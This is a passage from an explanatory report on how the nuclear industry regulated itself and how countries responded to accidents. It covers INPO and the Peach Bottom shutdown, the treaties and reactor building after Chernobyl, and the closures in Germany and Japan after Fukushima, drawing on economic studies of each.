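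INPO's inspectors had found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO brought the next inspection forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low", but he found the company's management defensive. The NRC came to much the same view in a June 1986 assessment. INPO inspected again that October and improved the grade from 5 to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately.

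Late in 1986 the company brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to management, and when that had no effect they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. Witnesses later told company interviewers about video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and at least one said that everybody in the room had once been asleep at the same time.

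Philadelphia Electric at first treated this as a problem with the plant's operators. Pate told the board's committee in August that the company had not changed its approach to management and that improvements were unlikely to last. NRC chairman Lando Zech rebuked the executives in September, and his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That month INPO gave the plant another rating of 5.

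In his letter to the board, Pate objected that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at headquarters. He recommended bringing in enough outsiders to change the company's culture, and asked it to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin replied to the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility and the company had hired 29 people from outside. He and the chairman, James Everett, left their posts that year. The first reactor restarted in 1989, two years after the shutdown.

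INPO had identified the underlying problem 27 months before the NRC closed the plant. Neither its grades nor the possibility that the insurer would read its reports persuaded the company to change. But the NRC had also known about the poor management for at least nine months and acted only after the engineers reported the sleeping operators. INPO was more useful after the shutdown, because the company could no longer wait for the complaints to stop and INPO's president could tell the board that the fault lay at headquarters.

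One failure is not enough to tell how often INPO's private warnings work, because if a chief executive receives a rating of 4 and fixes the plant, the evidence stays confidential.

### Did INPO make the plants better?

American reactors have improved greatly since the early 1980s. The table gives INPO's own figures, from its 2007 account and its section of the NRC's report.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
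|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output achieved | 63 percent | Above 91 percent | Above 93 percent (a slightly different measure) |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants | Rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows |
| Workers' total radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near the lowest ever |
| Rate of industrial accidents | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near the lowest ever |

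The NRC's own ratings are also good, with 90 of 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. But these ratings are not fully independent of INPO, because the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects.

It is much harder to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American plant joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules at the same time. Many reactors were out of service in the early 1980s while their owners made the changes that the NRC demanded after Three Mile Island, so INPO's starting figures come from an unusually bad period. Later, parts of the country opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that sold power at market prices lost money whenever their reactors stood idle. Owners also closed some of their weaker plants,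 which raised the average.

The United States has had no reactor meltdown since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. POGO quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 percent. If that estimate was right, there was about an even chance of going twenty years without a severe accident even if nobody improved anything.

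INPO's inspections have also missed problems. In 2002, when INPO had been inspecting American plants for more than twenty years, workers found that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry and blames weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, by which it means the values and behaviour that put safety first.

INPO's contribution is most credible where it did work that the NRC did not. It reviewed how headquarters managed a plant, moved experienced staff between companies, and circulated reports so that operators could learn from faults elsewhere. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor of similar design, but the warning did not reach the crew in Pennsylvania. INPO probably made such communication failures less common, though its own figures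 can't show by how much.

### Why the owners accepted it

Joseph Rees gives the best-known explanation for why companies gave INPO so much power in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which is based on more than a hundred interviews. He argues that an accident at one plant threatened the owners of all the others. The public did not distinguish carefully between good and bad utilities, and the NRC would impose new rules on both. A company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose its investment because of another company's mistake.

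Each owner therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. INPO's executives still make this argument. Jeff Place, who leads its work with the industry, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that a significant event at any plant creates difficulties for the whole industry.

Rees's argument explains why utilities wanted an inspector, but it does not show that they would obey one. A shared danger tempts each company to let the others pay for avoiding it, because a careless owner still benefits from the industry's good reputation. Philadelphia Electric benefited from other companies' efforts for years while ignoring INPO's advice.

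The chemical industry faced similar pressure after December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Like the utilities after Three Mile Island, American chemical companies feared for their reputation and expected stricter laws. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

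*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that factories must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join just to look good.

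Factories across the United States reported smaller toxic releases during the 1990s, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look like a success. INPO's figures are also before-and-after comparisons, so they could be misleading in the same way.

Responsible Care is an imperfect test of Rees's argument. King and Lenox measured routine pollution, and a company that feared another Bhopal might have spent its money on preventing explosions and leaks instead. The chemical industry also had many more companies, making thousands of different products, so its members would have been harder to inspect even if the association had tried. The study shows that a shared disaster and a shared promise are not enough, but it can't show which differences between the two industries mattered most.

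### The conditions behind INPO

In the NRC's 2026 report, INPO attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives, a focus on safety, broad industry support, accountability, independence and confidentiality. It does not list the NRC, which had to order Peach Bottom to shut down.

The cases suggest a somewhat different list of conditions for self-policing. INPO had few members, 27 companies in 2007 and 22 now, and each owner could lose a great deal from another's accident. The utilities of the 1980s mostly sold electricity to customers who could not choose another supplier, so they lost little competitive advantage by showing each other how they worked. Their reactors were similar enough for an engineer from one plant to judge another. If a plant performed poorly, its insurer could charge more and the NRC could close it. Responsible Care started with companies' fear for their shared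 reputation but without most of the other conditions.

Some of these conditions are now weakening. Companies developing new kinds of reactor compete for investors and guard their designs, and Place told Gallier that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so it can talk to some of them. It has had little contact with others, especially those planning very small reactors. Some developers are seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, under a pilot programme, and Place said INPO had not decided what to do about them.

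## Why did Chernobyl bring treaties within months but stop reactor building only in some countries?

After Three Mile Island, American utilities could decide among themselves to inspect one another's plants. Chernobyl was a harder case because fallout from the Soviet reactor landed on countries that had no say over Soviet plants. Governments still agreed on two treaties within five months, but they reached no such agreement about building reactors. Italy closed its nuclear plants, France finished the ones it was building, and Belarus, where about 70 percent of the fallout landed, later bought its first nuclear power station from Russia.

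### The explosion and its discovery

On the night of 25 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, north of Kyiv, were preparing to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. They let the reactor's power drop too far, and to raise it again they withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the nuclear reaction. In this Soviet design, the RBMK, the reaction speeds up when cooling water turns to steam, so a small surge in power can keep growing. When the operators tried to shut the reactor down, the graphite tips of the returning rods briefly sped up the reaction even more. At 1:24 a.m. on 26 April, explosions blew off the reactor's lid and the roof above it, and the core burned for about ten days.

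The Soviet government told local residents nothing for about 36 hours and did not notify other countries. On 27 April, rain fell on parts of Sweden while the wind blew from the south-east. At 7:30 the next morning, an employee's shoes set off radiation detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. The managers could not find the source, so they sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to the Kyiv Post.

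The Swedes suspected their own plants first. In *Accident and immediate consequences*, a timeline by the campaign group WISE International, a man who telephoned the research company Studsvik that day recalls finding its managers in a crisis meeting, thinking that one of their own laboratories was leaking. *Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, describes how instruments soon showed high readings all along the east coast and defence scientists ruled out a bomb test. Two employees of the Swedish geological survey (SGU) took a spectrometer onto a roof in central Uppsala and confirmed that the radiation was not natural, according to SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. By about 3:30 p.m. the authorities had ruled out the Forsmark nuclear plant and concluded that the fallout came from somewhere to the east.

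That evening the Soviet news agency Tass issued a terse statement that an accident had happened at Chernobyl. It was the first time the Soviet Union had officially disclosed a nuclear accident, according to the news report *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. The government had hidden the 1957 explosion near Kyshtym for three decades, but the contamination from that explosion stayed inside Soviet territory. In 1986 the wind carried contamination to countries with their own detectors, and the Swedes worked out in less than a day that it came from abroad.

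### Two treaties in five months

On 26 September 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN affiliate that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, adopted two conventions in Vienna. The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to warn its neighbours and the IAEA "forthwith" if an accident is likely to send significant contamination across a border. The Convention on Assistance sets out how countries can request help and gives foreign helpers legal immunity. Fifty countries signed at once, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification convention came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, including several international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification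 Convention)*.

Drafting the treaties took only four months, partly because much of the work was already done. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1984, which Soviet officials had helped to write, and Chernobyl turned them into an obligation. This fits the pattern Cairney and Zahariadis describe, in which a solution has to be ready before the problem draws attention. The IAEA also gave the Soviet Union and the countries it had contaminated a place to negotiate, since all of them were already members. Western governments were angry about the Soviet delay in reporting the accident, and any country near foreign reactors could imagine being the next to learn of an accident from its own detectors.

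The treaties also passed quickly because they required little of governments. They do not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear-armed states promised to report any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. A country that has an accident may insist that other governments keep the information it shares confidential. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference left this and similar proposals for the IAEA's board to discuss later. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

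The notification convention probably would not have made the Soviet Union report sooner. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said his government had been slow because it did not realise how large the accident was or that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the duty to report would not have applied until officials understood their mistake, and if it was false, they could have given the same excuse under the treaty.

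Blix said there was "no mood of dismantling" nuclear power among the agency's 113 members, and many delegates in Vienna hoped the agreements would restore public confidence. A country could therefore sign both conventions and go on building reactors without contradicting itself.

### Agreement on safety took longer

The conventions dealt with what happens after an accident. Preventing accidents meant examining how other countries ran their plants, and that work progressed more slowly. The IAEA raised its safety budget from $6 million to $8 million a year and planned to increase its voluntary inspections from three a year to 20 by 1988. Soviet engineers modified the remaining RBMK reactors to correct the faults that had contributed to the explosion.

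In May 1989 operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Like INPO, WANO sends engineers from other companies to review plants and keeps their reports confidential. Rees's argument about American utilities now applied across borders, because a Soviet accident had frightened people living near French and British reactors. But WANO was not backed by a single regulator that could shut a plant or a common insurer that could charge a careless operator more. A company that ignored WANO's advice therefore risked less than Philadelphia Electric had.

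Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member to keep its nuclear regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years, members exchange reports on their plants and question each other about them at a meeting. The NRC's 2026 report, which includes a section by INPO, is one of these. In 1986 Blix had said that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum standards, but the convention contains only general duties and no penalties. Governments adopted the treaty on reporting accidents within five months of Chernobyl but took eight years to adopt the one on safety, probably because a government gives up much less by promising to report an accident than by letting foreigners judge its plants.

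### Did reactor building stop in 1986?

The best-known recent evidence that Chernobyl changed the course of nuclear power comes from three economists, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a draft that they mark as preliminary. They collected IAEA data on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and measured how many reactors each country gained or lost in each year:

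yearly growth = reactors that started operating − reactors that closed

They then compared the years before and after Chernobyl, and separated the 15 countries that a standard index rated as democracies in 1985 from the other 19. Those democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors. The ranges below come from different versions of the calculation, some adjusted for national income or each country's existing trend.

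| Countries | Change in yearly growth per country after Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| All 34 | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors |
| 15 democracies | 0.7 to 1.2 fewer |
| 19 others | No change to 0.3 fewer |

The number of reactors rose steeply until 1985 and then flattened, mostly in democracies. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post about the draft on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, even credits the accident with ending nuclear construction in the United States.

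However, the draft counts operating reactors, which lag years behind orders. Utilities dropping plans for new reactors therefore cannot explain an abrupt drop in 1986, but older plants closing or half-built ones running late could. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023) summarises an earlier version of the research, which attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. That is plausible, since Three Mile Island also did most harm to unfinished plants.

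Chernobyl cannot explain much of the American plateau in nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues treat the growth of the early 1980s as a sign that Americans were still investing in nuclear power, but utilities were only finishing reactors they had ordered by 1973, so growth would have stopped even without the accident.

Two studies attribute roughly the same missing reactors to different accidents. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States had 188 fewer reactors in 2020 because of Three Mile Island. Makarin and colleagues extend the pre-1986 trend and estimate 173 fewer because of Chernobyl. At most one of these estimates can be right, and both assume that utilities would otherwise have kept building at about the old pace.

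Capacity under construction is a better measure because it reflects decisions sooner. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) used data from 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced capacity under construction worldwide, while Three Mile Island did not. In some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. A 2012 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei reviews, found that both accidents reduced construction. The measure is imperfect because it also falls when companies complete their plants and start no more. Csereklyei notes that construction starts had dropped sharply worldwide from 1977, nine years before Chernobyl.

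### The economic explanation

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* argues that fear only partly explains the fall in reactor building. About 20 new reactors a year came into service in the 15 years before the accident, and five years after it the rate was four a year. The article also cites slower growth in electricity use in rich countries, where power had stopped getting cheaper. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 could have generated all the electricity Americans used. Reactors in North America and Europe had also become expensive, at $6 billion to $12 billion each.

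Differences in electricity demand could explain why the slowdown in reactor building was concentrated in democracies, even if democratic politics played no part. Most of these democracies were rich countries where demand for electricity had slowed after the oil shocks. Csereklyei points out that the Soviet Union and its allies had regulated energy prices and large Soviet reserves of oil and gas, and did not go through the same slowdown in demand in the 1970s. Makarin and colleagues allow for national income, but income does not measure a country's need for new power stations.

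The economic explanation has weaknesses too. Csereklyei found no significant effect of interest rates, inflation or national income on reactor construction, although energy consumption did matter. Construction costs also depend partly on politics. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), a study of American states, reports suggestive evidence that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Protests and lawsuits cause costly delays, so some apparently economic effects may be the result of opposition. Scientific American describes another link between opposition and cost. When few plants are being built, fewer workers know how to build them, and correcting their mistakes adds to the bill.

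Chernobyl probably deepened and prolonged a slump in reactor building that had already begun. Its effect is easier to see in unfinished plants and in countries considering their next reactor than in the world total.

### Industries that gain from a rival's disaster

After a disaster in one technology, companies that sell the alternative have a reason to keep the public frightened. Coal and oil companies had such a reason long before 1986. In the 1960s, American coal companies, miners' unions and railways funded a joint lobby against federal support for nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues looked for evidence that such groups took advantage of Chernobyl.

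They first matched political donations to votes on nuclear bills in Congress between 1979 and 2014, comparing each legislator's votes over time. Before Chernobyl, members who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no less likely to support nuclear power. Afterwards, they voted against it more often. The change came entirely from close votes, in which 40 to 60 percent voted yes.

They also found that fossil-fuel companies' donations rose by about 40 percent relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle and stayed about 49 percent higher over the next decade. Both figures are uncertain, because they pass only the loosest usual test of statistical significance. The share of fossil-fuel companies that gave anything rose by about four percentage points, but those that gave did not clearly give more. The 1986 cycle had also begun 15 months before the accident, and the price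 of oil collapsed early in 1986, which gave oil companies another reason to seek support in Congress. A much larger rise after Fukushima, of about 145 percent, fits the economists' account better.

The voting evidence has two other weaknesses. Companies choose whom to support, so they may have given money to legislators who were already turning against nuclear power. The researchers also had to label each bill as for or against nuclear power, and their example of an anti-nuclear bill would have created permanent stores for nuclear waste, which many utilities wanted.

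The researchers used ChatGPT to sort articles from the three largest dailies in each state by their attitude to nuclear power. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more newspaper advertising after Chernobyl, but papers that already relied more on this advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles. A paper with twice the share of fossil-fuel advertising printed roughly 20 percent more of them. Editors may have been protecting their income, although papers in oil and coal regions may simply have had readers who disliked nuclear power.

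Britain offers a cleaner comparison because mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government had defeated the miners in a long strike a year before Chernobyl and saw nuclear power as a way to rely on them less. After the accident, MPs with mining-union sponsorship made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other MPs, when the average for all MPs was 0.02. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The miners' MPs also didn't talk more about hospitals, health or nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that they had simply become more worried about safety. The gap opened only in 1987, as a general election approached. Coal came up in 43 percent of all anti-nuclear speeches.

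This is good evidence that the miners' allies used the accident, but weak evidence that they stopped any reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters, and these MPs belonged to the opposition. In March 1987, less than a year after Chernobyl, the government approved a new reactor at Sizewell, on the English coast. It abandoned plans for more reactors in 1989, when it tried to sell the electricity industry and investors balked at the cost of nuclear power.

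### Where the 318 million life-years come from

Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl cost the world about 318 million years of life, because power stations that burn fossil fuels went on polluting the air. The calculation has two steps:

0.301 fewer reactors per country per year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 missing reactors

389 × about 816,000 life-years for each additional nuclear plant ≈ 318 million life-years

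The first step assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its pre-1986 pace. That is hard to believe for the United States, which accounts for 141 million of the lost life-years. The second step relies on satellite measurements showing that air pollution fell in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opened.

The steps also use different units. The first counts reactors, but the second measures the effect of opening a plant, which often has two or more reactors. Applying a whole plant's effect to each missing reactor could inflate the total considerably.

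The economists warn against taking the figure literally. Their pollution data begin in 2001, and they do not know whether a nuclear plant replaced more or less fossil fuel in the 1980s than it does now. They could not put a value on the meltdowns that might have happened at plants that were never built, so they do not claim that the slowdown did more harm than good. They do note that it harmed safety in one way, because democracies kept old reactors running longer and older reactors have more incidents.

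### Fallout and votes in Sweden

Sweden allows a sharper test of the accident's political effects, because rain brought down most of the fallout and some areas got more rain than others. In 1986 Swedish authorities measured radioactive caesium from the air across the whole country. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, compared those measurements with election results in 279 municipalities. He looked mainly at the Green Party, which had opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1981. The party won 1.5 percent of the national vote in 1985 and 5.5 percent in 1988, enough to enter parliament for the first time.

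The Greens did better in 1988 where more fallout had landed. A municipality with one standard deviation more caesium (a standard deviation measures how much places typically differ) had a Green vote about 0.19 standard deviations higher. The effect shrank to 0.13 in the elections of 1991 and 1994 and then disappeared. Fallout reduced the vote for the governing Social Democrats but did not change turnout, so people seem to have switched parties.

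Surveys suggest that people in contaminated areas worried more than people elsewhere about cancer and local air and water, but not especially about an accident in Sweden. These differences tended to be larger among regular readers of local newspapers. Mehic's main result holds up under several checks, including one for the mass death of seals in 1988, which also helped the Greens. The Greens already seemed to do slightly better in the same places in 1982, which is a reason for caution, though that difference was small enough to be chance.

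Sweden's nuclear policy hardly changed after Chernobyl. Its larger parties had already fought over nuclear power after Three Mile Island, when a 1980 referendum led to a promise to phase it out in the distant future. The anti-nuclear Centre Party now toned down its message because it wanted to govern with the pro-nuclear Moderates. The Social Democrats officially favoured closing the reactors, but the largest blue-collar union needed cheap electricity for the steel and paper mills where its members worked. Reactors produced about half of Sweden's power, and six were still operating in 2023.

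### Who stopped and who went on

Writers at the Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre, observe that the countries nearest to Chernobyl seem, if anything, to have turned away from nuclear power less firmly than those farther away. This suggests that fear of fallout did not decide which countries stopped building reactors.

| Country | Situation in 1986 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Four plants, supplying a few percent of its electricity | A 1987 referendum led to the closure of all four |
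| Finland | Favourable views of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent after the accident | Halted plans for a new reactor, then began one by 2005 |
| France | Little oil or gas of its own; a state building programme under way since 1974 | Completed the programme |
| Ukraine | Site of the accident | Mass protests in 1989, but nuclear power now supplies over half its electricity |
| Russia | Large state industry | Expansion stopped in the late 1980s and resumed with state support |
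| Belarus | Received about 70 percent of the fallout | Agreed in 2011 to buy its first plant from Russia |

Closing existing plants was easy only for countries that barely used them. Italy could manage without its four plants, but Sweden would have lost half its electricity and France far more. Ukraine needed its reactors even more after independence, when its economy collapsed. According to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, the 1989 protests drew huge crowds partly because people were protesting against Soviet rule as well. The movement lost much of its strength once Soviet rule ended. Chernobyl's last reactor ran until 2000.

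Besides a need for electricity, building new reactors required someone who would carry the cost for ten years and hold firm if voters objected. In France, the state owned the electricity company and had started its reactor programme after the 1973 oil embargo, which exposed how much fuel the country imported. In Russia, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, political liberalisation and Chernobyl together halted the industry's growth in the late 1980s, and a more authoritarian government later revived it with public money. Russia now sells reactors abroad to gain influence as well as income. It offered Belarus $10 billion in credit for a plant near the Lithuanian border, where there were few large customers for the electricity. Russia and China have supplied 19 of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000.

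Makarin and colleagues and *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* both emphasise that democracies are more open to opponents of nuclear power. France and South Korea are awkward cases for that argument. Makarin and colleagues count South Korea among the non-democracies because of its government in 1985, but it held a free presidential election in 1987 and went on building reactors for decades. State backing and a shortage of domestic fuel seem to explain more than the type of government, though authoritarian rulers may find state backing easier to sustain.

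World nuclear capacity kept rising after 1986, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). A fuel shortage can also revive interest in nuclear power long after an accident. In April 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) reported that another war in the Middle East was turning governments back towards reactors.

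## Why did Fukushima close reactors in Germany and Japan but not elsewhere?

After Chernobyl, Western supporters of nuclear power could argue that no Western regulator would have licensed the Soviet design. They could not say this about Fukushima Daiichi, whose American-designed reactors belonged to the largest utility in a rich democracy. Even so, most countries kept their reactors running after the accident in March 2011. Germany closed eight reactors that year and the rest by 2023. Japan switched off all its reactors and has since restarted 15.

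### The wave and the regulator

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast and cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the plant. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for waves of less than six metres. Seawater flooded most of the generators and electrical panels, and without cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted. Over the next few days hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of two of these reactors and of a fourth that had already been shut down for inspection.

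More than 150,000 people left their homes. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was a "profoundly manmade disaster". In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could hit the site, and managers had responded by asking for more research. The nuclear safety agency could have insisted on better defences, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The commission accused the government, the regulators and TEPCO of collusion. TEPCO belonged to WANO, the international association of operators founded after Chernobyl, but WANO's reviews at the time dealt mostly with how crews ran their plants and hardly covered whether a plant could survive a flood.

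These findings gave other governments a reason to continue using nuclear power. If the causes were a low sea wall and a regulator too close to the industry, a country could check its own flood defences and regulator without giving up nuclear power. Germany closed its plants even though its Reactor Safety Commission had checked them in May 2011 and found them better protected than Fukushima Daiichi against floods and power cuts.

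### Germany went back to an earlier plan

In 2000 Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power, and a law followed in 2002. The law capped how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years, so the last would have closed in the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's centre-right government disliked the plan and in late 2010 extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

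The extension had been in force for about three months when the tsunami struck. On 15 March Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut for three months, and an eighth was already out of service. On 27 March her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for nearly 58 years, and a Green politician became the state's premier. A commission on the ethics of energy supply then recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors shut and to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

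The anti-nuclear movement had been preparing for this vote since the 1970s. Olivier Deschenes, an economist who studied the closures, notes in *Out of phase* (2022) that opposition to nuclear power was a founding cause of the Green Party, and that many Germans remembered their fear after Chernobyl. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the exit. The German case fits Birkland's revised view that focusing events break deadlocks or speed up trends but don't create new politics.

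Fukushima shortened the average German reactor's life by about 12 years compared with the 2010 extension. It changed much less compared with the 2002 law, because the final closing date was nearly the same and several of the oldest reactors had almost used up their allowances by 2011. We cannot know whether the extension would have survived without the accident, since the Greens and Social Democrats had promised to repeal it if they returned to power.

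### Japan stopped its reactors one at a time

Japan's reactors shut down without a law requiring it. They stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident their owners could not get agreement to restart them. By 5 May 2012 all of them were off. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear electricity for almost two years. Before the accident, Japan generated about 30 percent of its electricity from reactors and expected to reach at least 40 percent by 2017, according to *Nuclear Power in Japan*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

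In September 2012 Japan's government moved nuclear safety regulation from METI to a new, independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA's new rules took effect on 8 July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Owners had to show that their plants could withstand larger earthquakes and tsunamis. They also had to build a separate backup facility that could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash.

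METI's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) stresses that owners of approved reactors also need the understanding of local communities before restarting them. Local consent has no legal force, but in practice companies wait for it. The NRA approved two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's plant on the west coast, in December 2017, but the first of them did not return to commercial operation until April 2026. TEPCO caused part of that delay through security lapses, for which the NRA barred it from running the plant between 2021 and 2023.

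The table comes from the August 2026 edition of *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*, published by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), another industry body. It accounts for all 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident.

| Status in August 2026 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
| Approved by the NRA, not yet restarted | 3 |
| Application under review | 6 |
| Application refused | 1 |
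| No application yet | 8 |
| Permanently closed | 21 |

Ten of the 21 reactors closed in Japan were at Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbour, Fukushima Daini. Nine of the other 11 produced less than 600 megawatts each, about half as much as a large modern reactor. The owner of a small, old reactor has few years to earn back the cost of upgrading it, so the new rules led owners to close reactors without being ordered to. The rules after Three Mile Island similarly led owners to abandon some half-built American plants.

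Germany and Japan stopped their reactors in different ways. German politicians wrote a closing date into law. Japanese politicians mostly wanted to restart the reactors, but had lost the public trust they needed to do so. Japan's reactors shut down even though the country had almost no fuel of its own and, as an island, could not import electricity from its neighbours as Germany could.

### The United States and China kept going

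The American NRC ordered no plant to close after Fukushima. It sent a team to study the accident, and in March 2012 it ordered plant owners to make safety improvements. Every plant had to be able to cool its fuel if it lost all its normal power, so owners bought portable pumps and generators, stored them out of reach of floods, and set up two national depots that could deliver more within a day. Reactors of the Fukushima type needed stronger vents to release pressure, and all plants needed better gauges in the pools that hold used fuel.

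In February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, the first it had approved for construction since the 1970s. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against, because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would make the safety changes prompted by Fukushima before it opened.

Few American reactor projects were left to stop when the Fukushima accident happened. In Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?*, Charles Ebinger, an energy specialist who supports nuclear power, writes that before the accident he expected no more than four or five new reactors within 10 to 15 years, and that little had changed since. Companies had proposed nearly 30, but shale drilling had made natural gas so cheap that two leaders of the nuclear industry saw no reason to build for at least a decade. The accident was directly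 linked to the collapse of a South Texas project, which TEPCO had planned to invest in and which fell through weeks after the meltdowns. American utilities did close several reactors from 2013 onwards, mainly because of cheap gas and costly repairs.

Five days after the tsunami, China's government suspended approvals of new plants and ordered inspections of existing ones, but work on reactors already under construction continued. Approvals resumed in October 2012, at first only for coastal sites, so plans for inland plants stalled. From 2022 to 2025 the government approved ten or eleven reactors a year. State companies build and own the reactors, demand for electricity was growing quickly, and opponents could not vote the government out. The pause probably delayed the Chinese programme by a year or two, and the restriction on inland sites may be the longest-lasting effect.

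### What the closures cost Germany

Coal-fired power stations also kill people through the fine particles they emit. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated how much the closures added to this harm.

Researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of what German power stations produced from 2010 to 2019. The model predicts each plant's output in a given hour from electricity demand, coal and gas prices, wind and solar output, and the limits of the transmission network. They ran it once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still running. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the closures, provided that the plants would have responded to more nuclear power as the model predicts.

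Coal power and imported electricity replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear output, even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Wholesale electricity prices also rose. A 2019 working paper by the same economists had given a higher estimate of about $12 billion and 1,100 additional deaths a year. Such totals depend on how many deaths researchers count and the value they assign to each, so the death toll is less certain than the direction of the effect. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also used hourly data and found that the exit increased carbon emissions.

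The closures also removed some risk of an accident. Jarvis and his co-authors argue that policymakers would have to overestimate that risk greatly to think the exit worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that Fukushima would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, or some €175 billion at the time. Dividing the lower cost estimate by that figure shows how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to pay off:

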